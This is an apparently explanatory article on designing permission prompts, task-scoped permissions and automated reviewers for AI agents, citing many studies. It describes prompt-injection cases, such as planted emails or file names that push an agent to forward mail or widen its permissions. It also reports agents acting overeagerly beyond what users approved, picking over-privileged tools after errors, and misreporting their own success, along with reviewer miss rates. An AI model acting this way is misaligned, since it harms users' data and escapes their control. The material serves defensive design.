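Suppose that one deletion in 500 would destroy a colleague's only copy of some measurements, which would cost $5,000 to repeat, and that each interruption costs 50 cents. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a question prevents 1/500 × 0.17 × $5,000 = $1.70 of expected loss early in the session, but only 50 cents later. The later amount equals the cost of the interruption, so the question becomes a net loss if it leads to any mistaken refusals or makes people less attentive to later prompts.

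Even the early question may not be worth asking once *h* is included. Suppose the 50 prompts contributed equally to the 12-point fall, so that each lowered *d* by 0.24 points. If 50 similar questions follow, each prevents 2.4 cents less than it would have, which makes *h* $1.20. That equals what remains of the $1.70 after subtracting the cost of the interruption. The prompts may not have caused the whole fall, so *h* could be lower, but a designer who leaves it out will make the agent ask too often.

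The rule compares asking with acting, but the agent also has to compare both with doing nothing, as LookOut did. It shouldn't go ahead just because a question isn't worth asking. In this example, deleting the file without asking carries an expected loss of $10, however attentive Dana is. If leaving the file in place would cost only $2 in inconvenience, the agent should leave it.

Better prompts change several quantities at once. The figures below for *d*, *f* and answering time come from the simplest and most detailed prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. The calculation assumes the same $5,000 loss and leaves out *h*. It values Dana's time at $50 an hour and assumes a mistaken refusal costs $10.

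| | Short description | Facts with combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions refused (*d*) | 45% | 76% |
| Wanted actions refused (*f*) | 8% | 14% |
| Time per question (*c*) | $0.23 | $0.46 |
| Net gain if 1 action in 500 is unwanted | $3.44 | $5.71 |
| Net gain if 1 action in 5,000 is unwanted | −$0.61 | −$1.12 |

The detailed prompt is better for risky actions but worse for routine ones, where it mostly adds mistaken refusals. People doing ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rarer, would probably refuse fewer unwanted actions than assumed in the table.

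### Sorting permissions without numbers

Few designers could put a dollar figure on every action. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, offer a procedure for smartphone platforms that needs only yes-or-no answers:

1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. Would misuse be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
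3. Did the user initiate the request? If so, build the permission into the control she uses.
4. Can the user alter the action? If so, again build the permission into a control.
5. Does the action have to work later, without her immediate approval? If not, show a permission prompt. If so, warn her at installation.

A photo chooser is an example of such a control. When someone picks two albums to share, her choice also gives the app access to them. She doesn't experience it as a security question, because she set out to choose photos.

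Felt and colleagues applied the procedure to 83 smartphone permissions, after surveying 3,115 users to find out which kinds of misuse they considered minor. They concluded that the platform could grant 55 percent automatically and build 23 percent into controls, while 16 percent needed a prompt and 6 percent a warning at installation. When they checked 20 popular iPhone apps against this scheme, they found that the apps would have shown an average of 0.25 prompts each, so most would have shown none.

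The same steps sort the actions in Dana's task.

| Action | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List file names and dates | Misuse would be a minor annoyance | The agent goes ahead |
| Move files to the archive | She can easily undo it | The agent goes ahead and keeps a log with an undo button |
| Open colleagues' files | She can narrow the request | She picks the subfolders |
| Email the owners in her name | She can edit the message | She reviews the draft and sends it |
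| Delete files permanently | She can change the selection | She unticks files on a list |
| Use an administrator's rights | None of the first four steps applies | The agent shows a prompt |
| Repeat the clear-out every month at night | She won't be there to approve it | She approves it in advance |

The steps correspond roughly to quantities in the rule. An undo button makes *L* small, and a request that names the action makes *p* small. Letting Dana untick one file makes *B* small, because she doesn't have to reject the whole list to save that file.

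The third step needs care with agents. Someone who taps a camera button wants that photo, but Dana's sentence started a series of actions she didn't foresee, so her request should count as initiating only what she named. On a phone, the platform also draws these controls itself so that an app can't trick the user. Similarly, the program that checks permissions should produce the list of files from the pending command, without relying on the agent's summary.

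*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends sorting actions into three tiers. The agent runs and logs routine, reversible actions, but waits for approval before taking irreversible ones. For actions in between, it announces what it will do and gives the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This interrupts the user less than a prompt would, but the action still goes ahead if Dana is at lunch and misses the notice.

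### Placing and grouping questions

A good answer at the start lowers *p* for every later action. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks each. With the original requests, between 13 and 54 of each product's tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When the researchers added a statement of scope to each request, none did. Because the researchers supplied the statements, the result shows how valuable such an answer is, but not that agents would ask for it. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked for clarification when users did not state their constraints.

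It is harder to decide when to ask later questions, because Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time and a mistake in a long task affects everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. People who found a wrong result at the end typically went back through the history to find the first wrong step, explained the correction, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Such errors are common in long tasks because even if each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds only 35 percent of the time.

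Zhou and colleagues built a model to choose the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. In one example, five steps had success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent. A user who had verified the first step would do best to check after the second step and again after the third, then let the last two run without a check between them.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the agent made its mistake early and about 2 percent when it made it in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. Each check was also quicker, because people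 had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine participants preferred checking midway.

This model accounted only for time, and the agent could redo any step. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible actions to future work and suggest mandatory checkpoints for them. Their result therefore suits the archiving part of Dana's task, where she could check the first subfolder before the agent continues with the others, but she has to check a deletion before it runs.

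Dana could check many deletions at once. Suppose the agent wants to delete 40 files, each with the 1-in-500 risk from the earlier example. Forty separate prompts would cost $20 in interruptions, while one list would cost 50 cents plus some reading time. Dana will examine each file less closely on a list, but even if her chance of catching a bad deletion fell to 1 percent, the list would prevent $4 of expected loss. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that group questions further by asking the user to approve a plan instead of each step. But a plan can't name files the agent hasn't found yet, so the agent learns little from the approval about whether the user wants those files deleted.

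Grouping works for items of the same kind, but not for different questions, since a yes does not answer one like "Archive or delete?" *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave models tasks to carry out with tools and answered every question they asked with a fixed yes. Simple permission questions then led to the action 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for questions that mixed permission with a request for information and 33 percent for questions about timing.

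An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. Dana's agent can check whether a backup exists without asking her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out how many failed searches an agent should tolerate before it asks. If asking causes little disruption, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models in customer-service tasks, using simulated users. It measured the burden on users by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or not worth asking.

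| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of asking's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Compared with never asking, allowing one question gave about half the improvement that unlimited questions did. Two human annotators also compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. Which one they judged more tiring depended mainly on whether the questions were worth asking, and hardly at all on their length. That suggests Dana would mind one long, useful list less than several short, pointless prompts. But the limit exempted confirmations that the task's own rules required, so the study doesn't show that an agent can safely stop asking about dangerous actions once it has used up its questions.

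### Who estimates the numbers

An agent could in principle apply the rule itself before each action. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that the agent estimate how much each possible question would improve its decision and ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptation of this method, it didn't reduce the burden on customer-service users, and its questions provided less benefit for the attention they required.

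Agents misjudge their own work, which adds to the difficulty. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini, after finishing its tasks, predicted a success rate of 77 percent when the actual rate was 22 percent. It therefore put its failure rate at 23 percent, less than a third of the actual 78 percent. An agent that underestimated *p* by the same factor would value the $1.70 question at 50 cents and might not ask it. Newer models may judge themselves better, but when one action in 500 is unwanted, even a small error in the estimate matters.

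Agents also choose their questions poorly. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions from agents and found that 53 percent were about something the user had already said, while 24 percent were about something the user had left out.

The loss is no easier to estimate. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, varied six features of risky situations:

- how harmful the action is in itself;
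- how many people or things it affects;
- how vulnerable they are;
- what else depends on them;
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect;
- whether anyone can reverse it.

An old spreadsheet in Dana's folder may look trivial even if five other people's analyses depend on it. Shang and colleagues took situations that models had handled safely and removed the chance of review. The models' next action was then unsafe in 52 percent of those situations. So an agent may not become more careful to make up for asking less.

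The result also depends on whose losses count. If the agent considers only Dana's losses, losing a colleague's measurements counts for nothing and asking is never worthwhile. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes. Fewer interruptions may explain the difference, or busier developers may have been more likely to switch. Either way, the difference gives the product's maker a commercial reason to estimate *p* and *L* low, while the user bears the loss.

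Felt and colleagues saw a similar conflict on Android. An app could send text messages through a control that Android provided or with a broad permission granted at installation, and developers often chose the permission. Training can push agents in the same direction. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents acted without confirmation after training with simulated users.

It is better for people to decide in advance which actions the agent must ask about, and for the agent to follow their decision. Horvitz noted that designers or users can set thresholds directly, without calculating utilities. Pochampally's results in *DelegationBench* also support this approach. All ten models tested asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, so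 the cause is unclear. But when three of the models had a written rule that determined whether to ask, they were 97 to 100 percent accurate.

### When the agent owes someone a question

Under the rule, a question is worth asking only for the mistakes it catches. An agent that is nearly certain a colleague would agree could therefore delete his old drafts without asking him. He might still object, even if he would have said yes, because the decision was his. Pochampally therefore treats the need for permission as a reason to ask even when the agent has every fact it needs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) builds the same idea into a formal model, which records permissions separately from the agent's beliefs. A confident prediction of someone's answer changes only the beliefs, so the agent still needs an actual grant of permission.

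Taken strictly, this would bring back a question for every action, which few people seem to want. In Pochampally's study, three computer-science students judged whether an agent should go ahead with various actions. They voted to go ahead 81 percent of the time when the user had requested the action and 53 percent of the time when she had requested something narrower. The sample is small, but the students evidently thought that a request can cover some steps it doesn't mention. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise found that practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can reconstruct it afterwards, as well as whether the system allows it.

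The case for requiring consent is stronger when the action is serious or the object belongs to someone else. Even then, approval from someone who hasn't read the request authorizes very little. If the agent needs to ask and nobody is likely to read the question, it can't act without asking, but it can ask at a better time or leave the files alone.

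## Letting the agent work out which permissions a task needs

Written rules make an agent's behavior more predictable, but few people could write a suitable set for every new task. Dana's request already contains some of the information needed to write them, since an agent clearing out old files has no obvious reason to send email or install software. Several research systems have a program read the request and draft the permissions. These systems draft the whole set before the agent starts, whereas AC4A's Infer mode drafts a missing permission after a refusal.

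### From a request to a set of permissions

The procedure has four steps:

1. The user's request goes to a language model, together with facts that an outsider can't easily change, such as the date and the user's name.
2. The model proposes the smallest set of permissions that should be enough for the task.
3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares each action with the set and refuses whatever doesn't fit.
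4. The set expires when the task ends.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request. In their example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting any email. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check. If Conseca refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can then propose something else.

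The model that writes Conseca's policy doesn't see the text of any email, so an instruction planted in an email can't change the rules that limit the agent. The instruction may still mislead the agent, which does see that text.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
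|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The last column refers to a planted email telling its reader to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do whatever her urgent emails asked. Conseca also refused some harmless steps that a task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the simple agent then got stuck. The trial was small, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, but it shows why a policy for each task is attractive. Conseca's policies allowed about as much work as the looser fixed policy and still stopped the forwarding in all but one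 task.

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSentry, a system for phones that relies less on free drafting. It turns the request into a structured description and assembles the rules from templates its developers wrote. Each rule specifies which agent may perform which operation on which resource, and for which task. AgentSentry refuses anything that no rule allows and withdraws the rules when the task is complete.

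In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to register for an app, which requires fetching a verification code from an email. The email also contains an instruction to send the user's private messages to an attacker. The rules for registration allow the agent to read mail from the app's domain but not to send any, so the agent gets the code and the attack fails. Templates probably make bizarre policies less likely, but they require someone to have foreseen the kind of task. Cai and colleagues report only this scenario, so AgentSentry's error rate is unknown.

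### A policy for Dana's folder

Suppose Conseca receives Dana's sentence, "Clear out the old files", along with her username, the date and a list of the folders and file names. It might produce this policy:

| Action | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Allowed in `/srv/shared` | The agent must find the old files |
| Move files | Allowed from `/srv/shared` to `/srv/archive`, except payroll | Moving frees space and is reversible |
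| Delete files | Refused | The request doesn't clearly ask for permanent deletion |
| Send email | Refused | The request doesn't mention email |

If the agent then proposes the `find` command that deletes everything older than two years, the program rejects it and returns the reason. The agent can propose moving the files instead, and Dana sees no prompt.

But the policy already settles whether to archive or delete, which the agent might have asked Dana. A language model chose archiving because it seemed safer. If it had read "clear out" as "delete", the program would have enforced that reading just as reliably. Fixed enforcement makes the outcome predictable once the policy exists, but it doesn't improve the model's guess. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers show the user the policy for approval before the agent starts. Dana would then get one question about four rules, which she could answer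 more sensibly than fifty questions about commands.

The policy also permits more than it appears to. In Conseca's prototype, a rule checks the text of a command, such as the path of the file to move. It doesn't check the file's age, so the agent could archive a report that a colleague saved yesterday. To prevent this, the policy would have to list the old files by name. The policy also checks each action separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email may be harmless while flooding someone's inbox is not, and their rules can't distinguish the two.

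### How often the set is too large or too small

A drafted set of permissions can include some that the task doesn't need (an over-grant) or omit one that it does (an under-grant). Noyan (2026) measured both in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 task descriptions from an imaginary company. Each description had a label listing the minimum permissions the task required, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan held back 100 of the tasks for the test.

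Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on the other 500 tasks. It over-granted on 23 percent of the test tasks and under-granted on 21 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples, over-granted on 42 percent and under-granted on 11 percent. Haiku would therefore interrupt or fail fewer tasks but give more tasks permissions they didn't need.

Much of this difference depends on a setting. For each permission, the model gives its confidence that the task needs it, and the program grants the permission if the confidence exceeds a cutoff. Where the cutoff belongs depends on the cost of each error. If *q* is the probability that the task needs the permission, *M* the cost of leaving out a needed permission and *E* the expected cost of granting an unneeded one, then granting is better when

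*q·M* > (1 − *q*)·*E*, or equivalently *q* > *E* / (*E* + *M*)

If an unneeded permission is as bad as a missing one, the cutoff is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the cutoff is 0.8. Riskier permissions should therefore have higher cutoffs, as they do in most of Noyan's settings. In the table, "excess risk" is the weighted sum of unneeded permissions per task, counting each high-risk permission as 3, each medium-risk one as 2 and each low-risk one as 1.

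| Cutoff for high, medium and low risk | RoBERTa: excess risk | RoBERTa: tasks under-granted | Haiku: excess risk | Haiku: tasks under-granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

Lowering the cutoffs reduces under-grants but adds excess permissions, and the tradeoff gets steadily worse. Between the last two rows, Haiku's excess risk more than doubles, while only one more task in a hundred avoids an under-grant. Noyan's standard for practical use, set before the experiment, was under-grants on fewer than 10 percent of tasks, with at least 90 percent of granted permissions being needed, averaged over the 15 types. Neither model met it at any setting.

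Permissions to read databases, email and the company's internal wiki accounted for 58 percent of RoBERTa's over-grants at the cutoffs in the second row, so special rules for those three could help. Under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, which makes them harder to fix.

With 100 test tasks, differences of a few percentage points could be chance. The test was easier than Dana's case in two ways. Independent experts agreed almost perfectly on which permissions each task needed, so the task descriptions must have been clear. The permissions were also broad. A model that correctly granted access to a database got full marks even if the task needed only one table in it, whereas for Dana the choice of subfolder matters most.

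Other measurements support the same conclusion. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that on *AuthBench*, a test of coding agents, leading models withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a similar finding that agents tend to give too much workspace access to the agents they delegate work to. A system in *PRISM* (2026) that assigns permissions from the task description alone was right about which were necessary 88.7 percent of the time, and agents using it completed 78.2 percent of their tasks.

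### What counts as the smallest set

Measuring these errors requires a definition of "necessary". In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove an action and check whether the agent can still do what the user asked. They count an action as excessive if the agent can complete the task without it or if the request doesn't authorize it. They applied this test to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill keeps a local record of a user's working hours, but when asked for a graph of the past week, it also sends the report and details about the computer to an outside recipient. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 did something excessive for at least one task. The same action can be excessive for one request and proper for another, so approving a skill once can't settle which of its actions are excessive.

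Removing permissions one at a time works when a computer can repeat the task safely. An agent can't safely repeat the deletion of Dana's original files, but it could test the deletion on a copy of the folder.

A task can also have more than one smallest set of permissions. Dana's agent could free the space with permission to delete files in the shared folder, or with permission to move them out of it and write to the archive. Neither set contains the other, and removing any part of either would stop the work. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that choosing between such sets is a security decision for which there is no standard rule. Ranking them by risk level often doesn't help. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one permission that reaches 355 points of access in its services and another that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives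 to whoever approves the permission, which in Dana's case leads back to the question of whether to archive or delete the files.

### Predicting what a person would allow

Even a perfect list of what a task needs wouldn't show what the user is willing to grant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied this with 205 people in the United States, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with the assistant's tools, with the options to share always, share this once, refuse this once or refuse always. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

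People chose "always share" for 56 percent of requests about entertainment but 22 percent of those about finance. Their answers also varied by tool within the same subject. When planning travel, they gave standing permission for their calendar 44 percent of the time but for their cloud drive 18 percent of the time, apparently because the drive held passport scans and visa records. Older people gave standing permission less often, while people who knew more about AI and used it more gave it more often.

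Participants overshared more often than they undershared, and none gave exactly the right permissions throughout. When they mistakenly believed that a task required the data the assistant asked for, they shared it 78 percent of the time. But they withheld social security numbers in almost half of the cases where the task required them. What a task needs and what a person is willing to share are therefore poor guides to each other. A cautious system would grant a permission only if the task needs it and the user is willing to give it.

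Wu and colleagues then built a predictor. A language model received a person's earlier decisions and facts such as their age group and attitude to privacy. A separate program added recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. Together they predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent on the 25.9 percent of cases in which the predictor was most confident. If it decided only those cases, the user would have to decide the rest.

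As with Chrome's predictions about notifications, a fixed answer would have done well. Always saying yes would have matched about 69 percent of the decisions in the data. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time. Adding their decisions on one to four earlier requests raised this to 77.7 percent, so the predictor learned something useful about individuals from only a few decisions. Even with the full record, it would have shared about 15 percent of the data that people had said never to share.

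Accuracy also varied widely between people, as it had for phone permissions. It averaged 97.6 percent for the most predictable fifth of participants and 69.7 percent for the least predictable fifth. For one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was 49 percent.

The predictor learned only from "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of all answers. In the other cases, people had asked the assistant to check with them next time. So the study shows how well a model can predict decisions that people are ready to delegate, but not whether they would welcome predictions about the rest. It also covered only data sharing, and someone who lets an assistant read a file may not want the assistant to delete it.

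### From predicted policies to written ones

Michael and Roesner arrange the 21 systems in their survey by how a user's wishes become the policy the system enforces, from the least user control to the most.

| How the policy arises | What it would mean for Dana |
|---|---|
| The system ignores the user's input | Everyone gets the same rules |
| A model predicts it from the request or the context | She types "Clear out the old files" and a model infers the rest |
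| A model translates the user's explicit instructions | She writes "archive, don't delete, and leave payroll alone" |
| A fixed program translates the user's choices | She ticks "move: yes" and "delete: no" |
| The user's own text is the policy | She writes the rules herself |

Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to save users effort. Six of these accept permissions stated in ordinary language, five predict them from the context, and one predicts them from the user's past decisions. Eleven systems state their rules in a formal language or base them on a formal method, which leaves less room for misreading. Twelve systems check actions without relying on a model's judgment, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same result.

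No system fully combines little effort, formal rules and predictable enforcement. Of the twelve that save effort, five also have predictable enforcement and two have formal rules, but none has both. Michael and Roesner see no technical obstacle to combining all three, since different systems already combine them in pairs. They may be right, but such a system would still have to turn Dana's five words into a precise rule, and the formal language can't supply what she left out. She could at least see in the rule exactly what the model had assumed.

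Users also need a way to correct a wrong assumption. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let them change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. The ability to make changes matters most for predicted policies, because the user may not find out what the model assumed until the agent is already working.

### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

A permission set limits what an agent may do, but the agent still chooses among the permitted actions. If it tends to choose the least powerful action that works, a permission set somewhat broader than the task needs does less harm.

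In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, three with limited privileges and three with more than the task needed. For example, to answer a question about someone's calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open email and files. The limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a more powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

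Six of the eleven models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30 percent of scenarios, and three did so in less than 10 percent. They were more likely to do it after a limited tool failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. The errors had nothing to do with privileges, so a more powerful tool was never the solution. In Dana's case, an agent that can't reach the archive for a minute might decide to delete the files instead.

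*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests that agents choose badly partly because they lack information about how much privilege each option requires. One common kind of access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, lets an agent use about 40 tools in every project the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarizing the open issues in one project takes only two read-only tools, but a token limited to those two wouldn't let the agent do a different task next, such as fixing the code.

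In one proposal, the agent starts with very few permissions and borrows more for a limited time, which draws on a budget that refills. Each minute uses an amount equal to the power of the borrowed permissions, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing, multiplied by a risk factor. The factor depends on how close the session is to a dangerous combination of three things: untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send something outside. It is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The agent can't borrow a permission that would add the third, however much of its budget is left.

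In the worked example, the agent has read public comments, which are untrusted, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission brings in a second element and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, borrows write access for six minutes and then returns it uses 93 units on the repair. Borrowing both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

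This proposal uses invented prices, but one part of it has been tested. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through the same 544 scenarios and added a privilege label to each tool. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary personnel form was labelled 3 out of 10, and writing directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks, was labelled 8.

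The labels reduced hasty use of powerful tools, which fell from 38.4 to 19.1 percent of scenarios in one model. But most models only delayed using powerful tools. They tried each limited tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful one, although retrying a limited tool once would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, the same model completed 51.1 percent of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8 percent with neither.

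Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but with no labels or added instruction it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried the limited tools once, then stopped and reported the problem. That counts as a failure to finish on the benchmark, though Dana might prefer it to a deletion. Newer models may choose better, but these eight varied enough that a designer can't assume a model will avoid powerful tools, so the permissions themselves have to be narrow.

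### When the agent reads something that asks for more

The main objection to drafting permissions from a request is that an attacker may influence the draft. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader permissions than the user intended. Coding agents are exposed because they read files of project rules before they begin. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aletheia* that an attacker who can edit such a file can mislead the agent into requesting excessive permissions. Their tool tests each permission that the rules require by running a task without it, and flags the file if the task still succeeds.

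Conseca fixes the permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted, so its security depends on separating trusted from untrusted text correctly. The prototype treats file names as trusted, because without them the model could hardly write a useful policy for a folder. But Dana's five colleagues and any program that saves files to the shared folder can choose the names there, and a name could contain an instruction to the model that drafts the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian raise the same possibility for email addresses. Trusting more information makes the policy more accurate but gives an attacker more places to put instructions.

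Fixing the permissions early also doesn't prevent attacks that use only permitted actions. A planted note could get Dana's agent to archive the files her colleagues are using, because the policy allows moving them. The policy would still block the agent from deleting them or emailing them to a stranger.

This protection also means that the set of permissions can't adapt to what the agent learns. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email. The necessary permissions depend on the email, which the drafting model isn't allowed to read. Dana's task could run into the same problem if the agent finds a note saying that the group's old recordings, on another server, also count toward the storage limit. The note may be true and useful, or somebody may have planted it. The agent has no permission for the other server, and if a note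 could grant it, anyone able to plant a note could get around the limits.

An agent can safely give up some permissions without asking. For example, an agent that reads a note saying "keep everything from the 2019 trial" can give up its permission to move those files. If the note is false, the files stay where they are unnecessarily, but nobody loses data. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a system called Progent that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval.

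The original set can also include permissions for foreseeable needs that become active only when needed. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to change a time limit in one file and may find that a related file needs the same change. The rules declare access to the related file in advance, but the agent receives it only when it reaches that step and loses it afterwards. Because the agent can't create new rules, it gets no access to an unrelated file of notes, however relevant that file sounds. Dana's policy could likewise let the agent open files in one subfolder at a time to judge whether they are still in use, and withdraw that access before the agent moves to the next subfolder.

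Another approach is to settle vague references before fixing the permissions. The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives the allowed operations from the wording of the task. If the task leaves a detail to be looked up, the system would have to ask the user while the agent is working. The agent can avoid this by filling in the detail before it submits the task. For Dana, it would replace "the old files" with a list of names. But the agent has to look through the folder to make that list, and whatever it reads there can influence what it lists, so Dana would need to check the list before any permissions are based on it.

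The agent has to ask Dana again when the task needs something nobody foresaw, such as the recordings on the other server. If she agrees, her answer becomes a new request and leads to a new set of permissions. If a task changes direction often, the agent will ask many of the questions the drafted policy was meant to remove.

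## Letting a second model approve in the user's place

Dana doesn't have to answer every question that the drafted permissions leave open. An automated reviewer can answer without getting tired, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, one blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers refused. But the reviewer has to judge what Dana has agreed to from her messages, which may not cover the question.

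### Which actions get a review

Claude Code's auto mode takes each action through a fixed order of checks, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The program applies the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule still produces a prompt.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the agent's working folder, mostly go ahead without review. Edits to certain protected files are an exception.
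3. The reviewer decides on nearly everything else, chiefly shell commands and network requests.

Some allow rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, are so broad that few actions would reach the reviewer. Auto mode ignores those rules while it is on.

Anthropic exempts file edits because reviewing each one would slow down routine programming, and because developers usually keep code under version control, where they can inspect and undo changes. Dana's shared folder has no version control. If the agent works there, it could overwrite a colleague's notes with its editing tool, and the reviewer would never see the edit.

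### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer gets the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and all tool output.

The agent's explanations could mislead a reviewer that read them, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Tool results are the usual route for prompt injection, so a reviewer that never reads them is harder to manipulate. A separate program scans the results for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

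Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at recognizing overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses of any combination tested, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. In Dana's case, the reviewer would see the path of the file the agent is trying to move, but not the listing that shows who owns it. Claude Code now supplies a few such facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the program checks for such changes and gives the reviewer the result.

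The reviewer's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't cover deleting a whole batch of them. The user can lift many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but Anthropic requires her to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. By that standard, "you can delete files" wouldn't authorize Dana's `find` command, because she would have to say which files.

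If the user types "leave payroll alone", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block actions involving payroll until the user lifts the limit. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the conversation grows long and the program condenses it.

### A fast check and a slow one

Reviewing every command carefully would be slow and expensive, so the reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single word, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the model receives the same information in a second stage, with instructions to reason before deciding.

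In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: actions from its employees' ordinary work, real overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had caught afterwards, and invented attempts to send confidential data outside.

| | False blocks among 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses among 52 overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 attempts to send data |
|---|---|---|---|
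| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

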